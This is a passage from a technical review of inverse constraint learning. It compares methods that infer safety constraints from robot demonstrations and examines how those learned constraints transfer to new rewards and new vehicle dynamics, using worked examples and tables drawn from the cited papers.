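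They also let the reward be uncertain. The program still recovered a box-shaped obstacle in full when the reward had 20 unknown weights that all penalised distance. But it learned nothing with only two unknown weights that could be negative, because the demonstrator might then have wanted a long path, which would explain her detours without any obstacle. So an observer can leave many details of the reward open, as long as none of the possible rewards makes the detour attractive in itself.

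Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, show that two different points on a flat floor are enough to locate a straight wall, provided the observer knows that the demonstrator was touching that wall at both. Without this knowledge, their algorithm alternates between estimating where the wall is and where it pushes on the demonstrator, and it may settle on an answer that isn't the best.

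Most of these methods require knowing the constraint's form in advance. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) removes this requirement, but Zhang and colleagues object that Gaussian-process methods scale poorly to large datasets and still require known dynamics.

### One trajectory and one unknown number

Zhang and colleagues offer two methods, which need very different amounts of data. The first assumes that the constraint's form is known but the dynamics are not. They train a neural network on one safe trajectory to predict the next state, and use it in the KKT conditions in place of the true dynamics. A program then finds the value of the constraint's one unknown parameter that minimizes the imbalance between pull and push.

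*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced ICSDICE. For two of the four simulated systems, ICSDICE received the same one-number constraint, along with trajectories from worse and possibly unsafe policies.

| System | Unknown number | True value | KKT estimate | ICSDICE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | Squared radius of an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
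| Quadcopter | Squared radius of an obstacle | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Lowest permitted position | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt (four-legged robot) | Lowest permitted position | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

Three of the estimates are good. The swimmer's error amounts to a radius of 0.22 instead of 0.20. On BlockedAnt, the estimate would forbid almost one unit of safe ground. Zhang and colleagues link this error to a demonstration that fits the KKT conditions less well. Since the program cannot forbid any demonstrated state, an estimate of −2.05 also shows that the robot never went below −2.05. The robot stopped well short of the real boundary, and the method put the estimated boundary near where it stopped, as in the corridor. ICSDICE was off by a similar distance on this robot, but its error is more dangerous because its constraint permits a unit of forbidden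 ground.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under some smoothness conditions, a small error in the learned dynamics changes the estimate by a roughly proportional amount. The result doesn't bound the error in the dynamics itself.

### Trying alternatives inside a learned model

Their second method, Counterfactual KKT, represents the constraint with a neural network and doesn't assume a form. It is also far hungrier for data. In the robot experiments it had about 50,000 demonstrated transitions per task, from 50 trajectories, so the one-trajectory result says nothing about how much data this version needs. It works as follows:

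1. Train a model of the dynamics on the safe transitions.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and add random noise to the actions, in 64 different ways. Use the model to predict where each altered sequence would lead.
3. Score each sequence by its reward over the 24 steps, plus an estimate of the reward still to come from its final state. Score the demonstrator's own actions in the same way.
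4. Keep the alternatives that score higher than the demonstrator's actions.
5. Train the constraint network to give these alternatives a positive average cost, while accepting the demonstrated steps and roughly satisfying the KKT conditions there.

In the corridor, one alternative would be to continue to 5 metres. The model predicts no obstacle and a higher reward, so the network learns to reject the move without anyone having to walk there.

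The estimate in step 3 guards against short-sighted comparisons. A robot that lunges forward may earn more reward for 24 steps and then fall over. The fall makes lunging a bad idea even if no constraint forbids it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an alternative with a higher score must break the constraint at one of its 24 steps. The reasoning is the same as for a single passed-up action, except that the demonstrator would follow the alternative for 24 steps and then continue in the best safe way. The proof assumes exact dynamics and a globally optimal demonstrator. It also assumes that the estimate of future reward equals the most she could still earn safely, or minus infinity if no safe continuation exists.

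The researchers acknowledge that none of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. Global optimality is a much stronger requirement than the local optimality behind the KKT conditions. If the demonstrator is good but not optimal, some of the alternatives that outperform her will be safe, and the network will learn to forbid them. The future-reward estimate is also fragile, because the method learns it from safe recordings, which contain no states where a violation has become unavoidable. An alternative may stay within the rules for 24 steps and end in such a state. The exact estimate would discard it, but a learned one may score it highly, and the network would then learn to forbid steps that broke no rule.

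The researchers checked the alternatives that the method kept against the true constraints, which they had hidden from it. Between 92 and 100 percent contained a forbidden state, depending on the robot. On HalfCheetah, none were in violation after the first step but 83 percent were after the last, so a one-step comparison would have missed these violations.

These percentages may overstate how much the reward comparison helps. The noise had a standard deviation of 2, although actions could only range from −1 to 1, so more than 60 percent of the altered values ended up at one of the extremes. If nearly all such extreme actions break the constraint, keeping only the rewarding ones adds little. On BlockedAnt, every kept alternative had already broken the constraint after one step. To tell whether the comparison helps, we would need to know how often the discarded alternatives broke the constraint,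 which the paper doesn't report. The check also used states predicted by the model, which may differ from those the robot would actually have reached.

### How well the learned constraints work

Zhang and colleagues first tested Counterfactual KKT on four two-dimensional mazes, with about 30,000 safe transitions each. They measured overlap by dividing the area that was both predicted to be unsafe and actually unsafe by the area that was either. The mean overlap was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to produce a constraint. For every method, they marked the 15 percent of points with the highest cost as unsafe. This allows a fair comparison between methods with different cost scales, but it tests only how each method ranks the points, not where it would draw the boundary.

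A planner that used the maps from Counterfactual KKT spent 4 to 9 percent of its time in forbidden areas, depending on the maze, compared with 14 to 21 percent with the maps from ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the planner spent up to 6 percent of its time there, because the controller cut across corners.

The next table covers the five robot tasks. BlockedAnt uses a different rule than in the single-trajectory test. Violations are the average number of forbidden steps out of 1,000. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the network gives a random forbidden state a higher cost than a random permitted one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of transitions in a separate, mixed dataset that the learned constraint permits, with the correct share in brackets.

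| Task and hidden rule | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, Counterfactual KKT | Ranking accuracy, Counterfactual KKT | Share permitted (correct share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 0.831 | 68% (77%) |
| BlockedAnt, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 0.616 | 53% (63%) |
| BlockedHopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 0.602 | 24% (45%) |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 0.993 | 36% (51%) |
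| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 0.705 | 20% (26%) |

Violations fell on all five tasks, by 35 to 97 percent. The evidence is weakest for HalfCheetah, where results varied so much across the ten runs that the difference could easily be chance. Reward rose on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper and fell on the other three. On Walker, SMODICE had only 37.6 violations, but its reward was also much lower.

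The ranking accuracies make these results harder to interpret. On BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper, the network was only slightly better than chance at telling forbidden states from permitted ones, yet violations fell by more than 80 percent. On HalfCheetah it was almost perfect, yet violations fell least. Perhaps the network rejects so much unfamiliar behaviour that the robot stays close to the demonstrations, which would reduce violations even if the learned constraint were wrong. The last column fits this explanation, since it shows that the learned constraint was stricter than the true one on every task. Ranking accuracy therefore matters more than the drop in violations for reusing the constraint on another task.

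The method needs both sources of evidence. With the alternatives alone, the network rejected every transition in the mixed dataset, and with the KKT terms alone, it permitted too many on four of the five tasks.

It also needs an accurate reward, especially an accurate slope, because the slope balances the push of the constraint. When the researchers replaced the true reward with a learned one, violations on BlockedAnt rose from 15 to 89. Training the learned reward to match the true slope reduced violations only to 67, and an engineer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't do this training.

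The researchers learned the constraint from purely safe data, but to train the robots' final policies, they used it to filter another 200,000 transitions per task, some from unsafe behaviour. They did this to make the comparison with ICSDICE fair, but it means the violation counts don't show what a team with only safe recordings could achieve.

### When unsafe recordings already exist

ICSDICE uses much the same argument as the lemma. It searches for what Liu and colleagues call "superior distributions", patterns of behaviour that some policy could produce and that would achieve higher reward than the demonstrator's. Under a hard constraint, each of these patterns must include a forbidden action. In each pattern, the method therefore assigns a positive cost to at least one action that doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

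ICSDICE searches for policies that earn more reward than the demonstrator. It uses existing recordings instead of a learned model, and a penalty keeps the search close to what those recordings cover. This avoids trusting a model far from its data, but some of the recordings must violate the constraint. If they were all safe, any policy that kept to the recorded actions would be safe too and couldn't earn more reward than an optimal demonstrator, so ICSDICE would have nothing to learn from.

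Both methods need to know the reward. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) does without it by starting from a few trajectories labelled as bad, such as recordings of drivers running red lights. It also uses a large unlabelled collection of trajectories that do the task well but vary in safety. A network learns to give each bad trajectory a higher total cost than an unlabelled one. The final policy imitates the unlabelled collection while avoiding actions with a high predicted cost.

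Some unlabelled trajectories may be just as dangerous as the bad ones, so individual comparisons can be wrong, but the comparisons are right on average. An earlier method, *SafeDICE*, also learns from bad and unlabelled trajectories, but Burnwal and colleagues criticise it for assuming that every unlabelled trajectory is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe. On six simulated tasks, OSIL's policies were about as safe as one trained with the true rewards and costs, and the paper reports a nearly 2.8-fold improvement over the best competing method. When the researchers cut the number of bad trajectories in one navigation task from 50 to 5, safety gradually worsened.

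OSIL can miss a danger that nobody has labelled. Suppose routes A and C are both unsafe, but all the bad examples use A, while trips along C appear in the unlabelled data. Training then lowers the cost assigned to C, and the policy may copy those trips. OSIL also needs many unlabelled trajectories that do the task well, which its developers call a key limitation.

The choice between these methods depends mostly on what data a team already has. If it has only safe demonstrations, a reliable reward and a constraint of known form, solving the KKT conditions directly is the obvious place to start. If the form is unknown, Counterfactual KKT is reasonable given tens of thousands of safe transitions and a near-optimal demonstrator. ICSDICE makes sense for a company whose years of driving logs already include near misses, which are the best evidence of what lies beyond the boundary, but it would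 be wrong to crash cars to collect such data. OSIL suits tasks where people can recognise an incident more easily than they can write down a reward. It also avoids the corridor mistake, because it doesn't infer anything from where a demonstrator stops. All of these methods still need recordings of varied tasks.

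## Reusing the constraint with a new reward

An engineer who has inferred a constraint can give it to a robot with a new task as either a separate cost function with a limit or a reward correction, which is a penalty added to the new task's reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then optimize the corrected reward. The correction is simpler to learn and to use, but a penalty that was large enough for the old task may be too small for the new one.

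### The case for a reward correction

Inverse constraint learning usually involves three nested problems: choosing the cost function $c$, adjusting the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ that scales the penalty for violations, and training a policy. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen and colleagues argue that adjusting $\lambda$ is unnecessary. The policy depends only on the product $\lambda c$, and the learner is free to choose $c$. If route A needs a penalty of 1.5, a cost of 1.5 with no multiplier works as well as a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 1.5.

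The paper proves that the two problems are equivalent if multiplying any candidate cost function by a positive number gives another candidate. Networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 don't meet this condition, so the best version of the method uses outputs without a fixed upper bound. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated control tasks. In most of them, part of the track was off limits. They compared it with a later implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method, which keeps the multiplier. A basic version of the simpler method broke the rules significantly less often on three of four summary statistics. They then refined this version by keeping learned costs near zero on demonstrated steps, estimating future reward and future cost separately, and periodically resetting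 part of the network. The refined version also earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four statistics.

On the two-legged runner, both methods still had violation rates near zero when the researchers made 20, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations unsafe. The simpler method earned more reward, but the reward difference was significant only at 20 percent.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the multiplier, because the two methods also trained their policies with different algorithms. When the researchers rebuilt the older method with their own training algorithm, it performed poorly. Results also varied a lot between runs. More importantly for reuse, each robot's task and environment stayed the same, so a penalty only had to be large enough for the reward it was fitted to.

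### A penalty that is too small for the next task

Yue and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the reward changes. In their example, which works like the one in Liu and colleagues' survey, a demonstrator avoids the more rewarding of two paths because of an unsafe state. A penalty of 1.5 on that state explains her choice, and an engineer reuses the penalty where the rewards are slightly different.

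| | Unsafe path, before penalty | Unsafe path, after penalty | Safe path | Path with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Safe |
| Target | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Unsafe |

The penalty fails because the difference in reward between the paths has grown from 1 to 2. A hard constraint would still exclude the unsafe path.

Even a change of units can defeat a penalty. In a second example from the paper, a robot crosses a small grid to a goal worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.7. At the decisive square, going straight ahead through the unsafe state is worth 4.9 and going round it is worth 2.4. A penalty of 3 reduces the first figure to 1.9, so the robot goes round. If the goal is worth 20 instead, going straight ahead scores 6.8 after the penalty and going round scores only 4.8. The penalty stops working once the goal is worth just over 12, although the robot has the same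 goal and the same routes. (The paper's target also adds some random movement, which lowers the value of going round to 4.0.)

Treating the constraint as hard is an assumption. The demonstrator gave up a reward of 1 to avoid the state, which is consistent with an absolute rule but also with a dislike equivalent to a penalty of 1.2. If it was only a dislike, she would take the "unsafe" path in the target environment herself, and a robot that always avoided it would be over-conservative. The engineer needs another reason to believe the rule is absolute.

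### Where the hard constraint protects

Yue and colleagues prove a safety lemma for hard constraints. They define an environment's violating region as the actions that would earn more reward there than the demonstrator's policy. If the error in the estimated costs is small enough, the inferred cost function is guaranteed to prevent the agent from taking any action that is in the violating regions of both the source and the target. This covers fewer actions than the two-path example might suggest.

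An action can therefore be forbidden without being in the source's violating region. Of the three routes, for example, A and C are truly forbidden, but the source demonstrations gave the learner reason to forbid only A.

| Errand | Reward for A, B, C | Violating region | Covered by the lemma | Route the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3, 2, 1 | A | | B |
| First new errand | 4, 2, 1 | A | A | B |
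| Second new errand | 3, 2, 4 | A and C | A | C |
| Third new errand | 1, 2, 3 | C | Nothing | C |

On the first new errand, the constraint works as intended, keeping the robot from taking A even though the new reward favors A more than the old one did. On the second, the lemma still holds because the robot doesn't take A, but the robot breaks the rule by taking C. On the third, the regions don't overlap, so the lemma gives no guarantee.

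This gap arises because the feasible set that Yue and colleagues defined in 2024 contains only the costs needed to explain the demonstrator's choices. A reward correction leaves the same gap, since explaining the recordings doesn't require a penalty on C.

The lemma also assumes that the new policy obeys the limit. In practice, training often relies on a multiplier that may not have risen high enough to enforce it. *ILCL*, which learns rules about the order of events, reused a learned peg-insertion rule on holes at new angles. Its policies broke the true rule in 63.3 percent of episodes, mostly by small amounts. The paper attributes this partly to the multiplier method, which softened the constraint in favour of high reward. A constraint defined as hard can therefore act like a penalty during training, so the engineer should check whether the finished policy obeys the learned constraint before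 concluding that the constraint is wrong.

### Why a soft constraint loses the guarantee

A soft constraint limits the total cost, so it doesn't rule out any particular action. Whether the robot can take a shortcut without exceeding the limit depends on what else it does on the same trip. A new reward can therefore change whether the shortcut is allowed, even if the dynamics stay the same.

Suppose a delivery requires crossing a busy road. The crossing has a cost of 1, which uses up the limit of 1, so the demonstrator avoids a shortcut through a building site. Any positive cost for the site would explain this. If its true cost is 2 but the learner infers 0.5, both cost functions predict the same behaviour on this errand. On a new errand with no road to cross, a robot using the learned function can go through the site without exceeding the limit by its own estimate, but the true cost is twice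 the limit. The site is in the violating regions of both errands, so the lemma would have ruled out this error under a hard constraint.

Yue and colleagues recover the guarantee only under two further conditions, that the dynamics don't change and that the policies optimal in the source remain optimal in the target. The second condition fails in the delivery example. They still prefer a cost function to a correction because changing the reward doesn't alter a policy's cost, but does directly alter the balance between reward and penalty.

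Their soft-constraint test supports this. On one small grid with a limit of 0.015, they learned from a goal worth 1 and then raised its value in steps of 0.2. The corrected rewards gave safe policies up to a goal value of 1.4 and unsafe ones from 1.6. The learned cost function gave safe policies at every value up to 2.

When some risk is allowed, a fixed penalty has the further weakness that it can't control how often a robot takes each route. The robot will mix routes A and B only if the penalty makes them equally attractive, and then taking A on every trip scores as well as taking it on one trip in ten. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to argue that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks with a permitted level of risk.

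Sometimes no penalty selects the right route. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, proves this for a simple optimisation problem. As an example with three routes, suppose A earns 3 at a cost of 1, B earns 1.5 at a cost of 0.5, and C earns 1 at no cost. If the cost limit is 0.5, B is the best single route. But A scores highest when the penalty is below 2 per unit of cost, and C scores highest when it is above 2, so no penalty selects B. A robot that may choose at random could do better by mixing A and C, but something other than the penalty would have to set the proportions.

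### What the samples are

Yue and colleagues also compare how much sampling each form requires. With $N$ state-action pairs, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, their upper bounds are

$$n_{\text{correction}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2N}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad n_{\text{cost}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2N}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

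Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, and $\tilde O$ omits logarithmic terms. The bound for cost functions has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is about 11 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.7 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. The paper traces the extra factor to the reward advantage, which the learner must estimate to decide which actions need a cost.

The other terms can widen the gap. The number $\sigma$ grows as the highest possible cost rises and as the smallest nonzero reward advantage shrinks. The effect of small advantages makes sense, because the learner has to distinguish an action that earns slightly more than the demonstrator's from one that earns slightly less. If rewards and costs go up to 1 and the smallest advantage is 0.1, the remaining terms contribute a factor of about 1,170 at a discount factor of 0.99.

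These numbers count simulator queries, not demonstrations. For each query, the learner picks a state and an action, and the simulator returns one possible next state and one action the demonstrator would take in the chosen state. A seven-by-seven grid with eight moves has 392 state-action pairs, and the learner samples every pair repeatedly, including those in states the demonstrator would never visit. A team with fifty recorded trips therefore can't use the formulas to find out whether it has enough data.

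Both bounds are upper limits on the number of queries a particular sampling strategy needs, and a better proof might lower either of them, so they don't prove that cost functions need 10,000 times as many queries as corrections. They also require the same numerical error for costs as for corrections, even though the scale of a hard constraint's cost is arbitrary and knowing whether the cost is positive would be enough. The bounds make it plausible that corrections take fewer queries to learn, especially when rewards far in the future matter, but I wouldn't use them to estimate how many queries a project needs.

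### Four small grids

Yue and colleagues then compared the two forms on four seven-by-seven grids. The agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden squares, each of which had a cost of 1. The discount factor was 0.7, and the researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds. In the source, 5 percent of moves were random and the goal was worth 1. In the target, 10 percent were random, and the goal was worth more:

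| Grid | Goal reward, source | Goal reward, target | Policy from the correction, target | Policy from the cost function, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | Unsafe | Safe |

In the source environment, policies trained with corrections reached safe, high-reward behaviour sooner than those trained with cost functions, as the bounds would suggest. In the target environment, the policies trained with corrections entered forbidden squares, while those trained with cost functions reduced their total cost to zero and came close to the best safe reward.

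The result is clear, but the change of task was very mild. The goal stayed in the same square and was the only source of reward, so raising its value didn't change how the routes ranked. Apart from the extra noise, the violating regions were the same in source and target, which is the most favourable case for the safety lemma. The grid experiments didn't test the problem of route C, where a new task makes a different forbidden action attractive. They show that a fixed penalty fails when rewards get bigger, and multiplying the correction by the same factor as the goal reward would have avoided most of that failure.

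The researchers also ran the comparison outside grid environments, on the two-legged runner, which had to stay out of a region behind its starting point. For the target, they multiplied the reward by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. The correction learned faster in the source but failed to prevent violations in the target, where the cost function did better at preventing them. It's hard to say how much of this was due to the reward, since the reward change was small and the noise changed at the same time. The test used only three seeds and one robot, so it is weak evidence about new tasks in general.

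### Would a larger penalty be enough?

In the two-path example, any penalty above 2 would have kept the robot safe in both environments. Massiani and colleagues prove a more general result for hard constraints, assuming deterministic dynamics and a bound on how long an unavoidable failure can take to happen. Under these conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy for the penalised reward is safe and earns as much as any safe policy can.

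Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give a formula for a sufficient penalty. They charge it at every step after a failure, and it must satisfy

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step, and $H$ is the longest time between failure becoming unavoidable and actually happening. The next table assumes a lowest reward of 0 and a delay of 10 steps.

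| Highest reward | Discount factor | Penalty per step must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.99 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 34.4 |
| 15 | 0.7 | 516 |

The required penalty grows in proportion to the rewards. It also grows very quickly when the agent discounts the future heavily, because a failure ten steps away then barely counts. An engineer who moves to a task with higher rewards has to recalculate the penalty, as Thomas and colleagues' algorithm does during training.

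In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) look for a single penalty that works for every task whose rewards stay within a known range. Their penalty is the width of that range times the longest expected time to finish, divided by a measure of how much control the agent has over where it ends up. With rewards between −0.1 and 1 and at most 20 expected steps, the penalty is 22 if the agent has full control and 44 if it has half as much. In their tests on a grid with lava, penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, and larger ones slowed learning. Massiani and colleagues likewise warn that very large penalties can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems.

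A larger penalty therefore answers Yue and colleagues' objection when the rule is absolute and the engineer knows the range of future rewards. A separate constraint doesn't need that range, because its multiplier adjusts to the new task. Neither approach helps if the learner has put the penalty in the wrong place. All three penalty papers start from a known set of unsafe states, but inverse constraint learning has to infer that set. Multiplying a learned correction by 100 turns a stray penalty of 0.05 on a safe square into a penalty of 5, which may be enough to keep the agent off it.

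### Learning a correction, reusing a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues point out that the engineer can use their learned penalty as the cost function in a new constrained problem, and fit a new multiplier to the new task, instead of keeping the penalty fixed. In the two-path example, the penalty of 1.5 becomes a cost of 1.5 with a limit of zero, which rules out the unsafe path again. Yue and colleagues' examples are therefore a reason not to carry over a fixed penalty, but they don't show whether the simpler method is a good way to learn a constraint.

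Hugessen and colleagues conclude that nothing is lost in transfer, but they didn't test transfer. Their method keeps costs near zero only in states that appear in the demonstrations, and costs elsewhere can grow. With a cost limit of zero, even a tiny positive cost rules out a safe state, so the engineer has to choose a cutoff below which costs are ignored. A cutoff that is too high would allow forbidden states. Demonstrations of other tasks can help set the cutoff, because under a hard constraint the cost of every state that a safe demonstrator enters must be below it.

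## Reusing the constraint with new dynamics

At 20 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, and a loaded van that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 50. (The stopping distance is $v^2/(2a)$ for speed $v$ and deceleration $a$.) Both drivers follow the same rule, which is not to hit the wall ahead. But an observer shown only safe driving will see the car stay at least 25 metres from the wall at that speed and the van at least 50, and may learn a different constraint from each.

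Suppose the van is 40 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s. It hasn't crashed yet, but the driver can no longer prevent a crash. This state is outside the failure set, which contains only crashes, but inside the van's backward reachable tube. The same state is safe for the car. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, uses the same braking formula to separate states that are collision-free now from states in which a robot can stay collision-free. A constraint on distance alone can't separate them because it ignores speed and braking.

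In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues prove that an ideal version of inverse constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube instead of the failure set. The tube depends on the dynamics, so a constraint learned from one vehicle still reflects that vehicle's braking ability when an engineer applies it to another.

### Why safe demonstrations reveal the tube

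The proof starts with a lemma about two drivers with the same reward and the same vehicle. One must never hit the wall, and the other must never enter the tube. Anyone who enters the tube eventually hits the wall, so the driver who avoids the wall also avoids the tube. The tube contains the failure set, which here is the wall, so the driver who avoids the tube also avoids the wall. Both drivers therefore have the same permitted policies and the same best ones, so no one can tell from a recording which rule either driver is following.

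The lemma leaves open which of the two sets an algorithm will return. To settle this, Qadri and colleagues assume that the demonstrator keeps some randomness and so visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally. They also train a policy with no constraint, which visits every state, including those in the tube. An ideal classifier that separates the two sets of visits gives each state the cost

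$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{free}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demo}}(s)},$$

where $\rho_{\text{free}}(s)$ is how often the unconstrained policy visits state $s$ and $\rho_{\text{demo}}(s)$ is how often the demonstrator does. Inside the tube the demonstrator's frequency is zero, so the cost is infinite. Everywhere else both frequencies are positive and the cost is finite. For example, a safe state that the unconstrained policy visits ten times as often has a cost of 2.3. The states with infinite cost are exactly the tube, and a single round of training is enough to find them.

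Real demonstrators don't visit every safe state. Demonstrations of many tasks can cover more of them, and the result still holds if all the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. The classifier also gives infinite cost to safe states that nobody visited, so the learned set consists of the tube and those states.

The proof is less general when there are disturbances such as wind. The paper counts a state as part of the tube if, whatever the driver does, some possible wind would push the vehicle into the obstacle. A driver on a calm day can pass through such a state unharmed, which contradicts the lemma's claim that entering the tube leads to failure. The result therefore holds only if demonstrators face the worst wind or drive as if they might.

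Qadri and colleagues compare learning the tube to learning a value function, which predicts future reward, instead of the reward itself. Both make it quicker to find a good policy in the same environment, because some of the planning is already done. But that planning assumed the old dynamics, so both are harder to reuse in another environment.

### Swapping the car's constraint and the van's

The numbers in this subsection are illustrative, not experimental. Suppose an algorithm has learned from the car that the distance to the wall must be at least $v^2/16$ metres, which is 25 metres at 20 m/s. An engineer then installs this constraint in the van, which needs at least $v^2/8$ metres.

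The outcome depends on how the van's controller uses the constraint. A controller that checks only the present state lets the van continue at 20 m/s until it is 25 metres from the wall. The van then brakes as hard as it can and hits the wall at about 14 m/s.

A controller that plans the whole stop does better with the same constraint. By the time the van has slowed from 20 m/s to a speed $w$, it has travelled $(400-w^2)/8$ metres, and the constraint requires another $w^2/16$ metres ahead of it. The total is largest when $w=0$, where it is 50 metres. The planner therefore starts braking at 50 metres, which is correct for the van even though the constraint came from the car. Planning ahead keeps the van safe only if a feasible plan exists at the start. If the van is already at 40 metres when the planner takes over, every plan breaks the constraint.

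A planner that looks only part of the way ahead falls between these cases, since the van takes five seconds to stop.

| How far ahead the planner looks | Shortest distance it accepts at 20 m/s | Distance the van needs |
|---|---|---|
| Present state only | 25 m | 50 m |
| 1 second | 34 m | 50 m |
| 2 seconds | 41 m | 50 m |
| 4 seconds | 49 m | 50 m |
| 5 seconds or more | 50 m | 50 m |

With a two-second plan, the van can get 9 metres too close before the planner has no feasible plan left. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* explains that the usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a state from which the robot can remain safe. Here, the plan would have to end with at least the van's own stopping distance to spare. A short plan is then enough, but somebody has to work out that stopping distance, because the borrowed constraint doesn't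 contain it.

In the other direction, the car inherits the van's constraint and starts braking 50 metres from the wall. This is safe with either kind of controller, because a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can also brake at 4. But the constraint is over-conservative and makes the car brake 25 metres earlier than necessary. It can also make a task impossible. A car that starts 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s violates the constraint from the start, so a planner with a hard constraint finds no solution, although the car could stop with 15 metres to spare.

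### The simulated car

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car whose state was its position and heading. The car had to drive from a start to a goal without touching a round obstacle of radius 1, while a disturbance pushed it at speeds of up to 0.6 along each axis. Its default forward speed was 0.6. The agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the less agile version by up to 0.7.

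These settings explain why the two tubes differ. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of 0.85. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a strong push can carry it into the obstacle even when it starts some distance away. The researchers computed both tubes with a standard solver on a grid of eight million points. The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle, and the less agile car's was larger.

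Qadri and colleagues then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm on demonstrations from about 200 tasks, each with its own start and goal. Programs with access to the obstacle's location generated the demonstrations. The learned constraints resembled the computed tubes, and the less agile car again had the larger constraint. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to sparse coverage of parts of the environment. They couldn't easily add tasks because the algorithm trains a full policy for each one.

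This is reasonable support for the theorem, but the evidence that the learned sets match the tubes is mostly visual. The paper's numerical scores, averaged over three runs, compare the learned sets with the obstacle instead.

The researchers derived three transfer cases from theory and did not train policies with swapped constraints. They assumed that a less agile car's tube always contains a more agile car's tube, and that the new policy takes the whole future into account.

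| Source of the constraint | Reused on | Prediction in the paper | Braking example, with full planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very agile car | Less agile car | About right | Right |
| Less agile car | More agile car | Over-conservative | Over-conservative |
| Moderately agile car | Non-agile car | Over-conservative | Right |

The last prediction appears to be a mistake. By definition, a non-agile car that is outside its own tube can stay outside it indefinitely. The moderately agile car's tube lies inside that tube, so the non-agile car stays outside both, and the borrowed constraint doesn't rule out anything it could safely do. The van's planner, for example, still began braking at exactly 50 metres when it used the car's constraint. Under the paper's assumptions, a borrowed constraint is over-conservative only when the target is more agile than the source. A constraint from a more agile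 source is harmless if the planner looks far enough ahead, but it is dangerous for a controller that checks only the current state.

### Why some transfers had already worked

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues transferred a learned constraint between simulated robots with good results. They learned the constraint from a four-legged ant that had to stay out of the region where its position $x$ was below −3. They then trained two new agents under the same constraint, an ant with two disabled legs and a simple robot called Point. Point earned reward for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. About 40 percent of that circle lies in the forbidden region, so the reward strongly encouraged Point to violate the constraint.

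Both new agents matched the performance of demonstrators that knew the rule. Constraints from two comparison methods prevented all violations but were so strict that agents trained under them earned less than an agent that ignored the rule and had its runs cut short at the first violation. The adapted imitation method, one of these two, had done just as well on the original ant, so good results in the source environment didn't predict good transfer here.

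The theorem helps to explain the successes. The true rule concerned only position, and the ant could probably stop or turn within a short distance of the boundary, so its tube would be almost the same as the failure set. Qadri and colleagues point out that most earlier work used agile systems like this, which hid the difference between the tube and the failure set. Disabling two legs also made the ant less agile, and a constraint does not become over-conservative when it is transferred to a less agile system.

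The training procedure also helped, because Anwar and colleagues trained each new agent on the total cost of its trajectories, so it could learn to turn back early enough for its own body. For Point they also had to relearn the constraint from the ant's position alone, because the rest of the ant's state described joints that Point doesn't have. A network given only position can't learn that the stopping distance grows with speed. The results are good evidence that a simple boundary transfers between bodies that can easily stay behind it. Testing the van's problem would take a heavy or fast-moving robot that needs a long distance to stop.

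### Taking the dynamics out of the constraint

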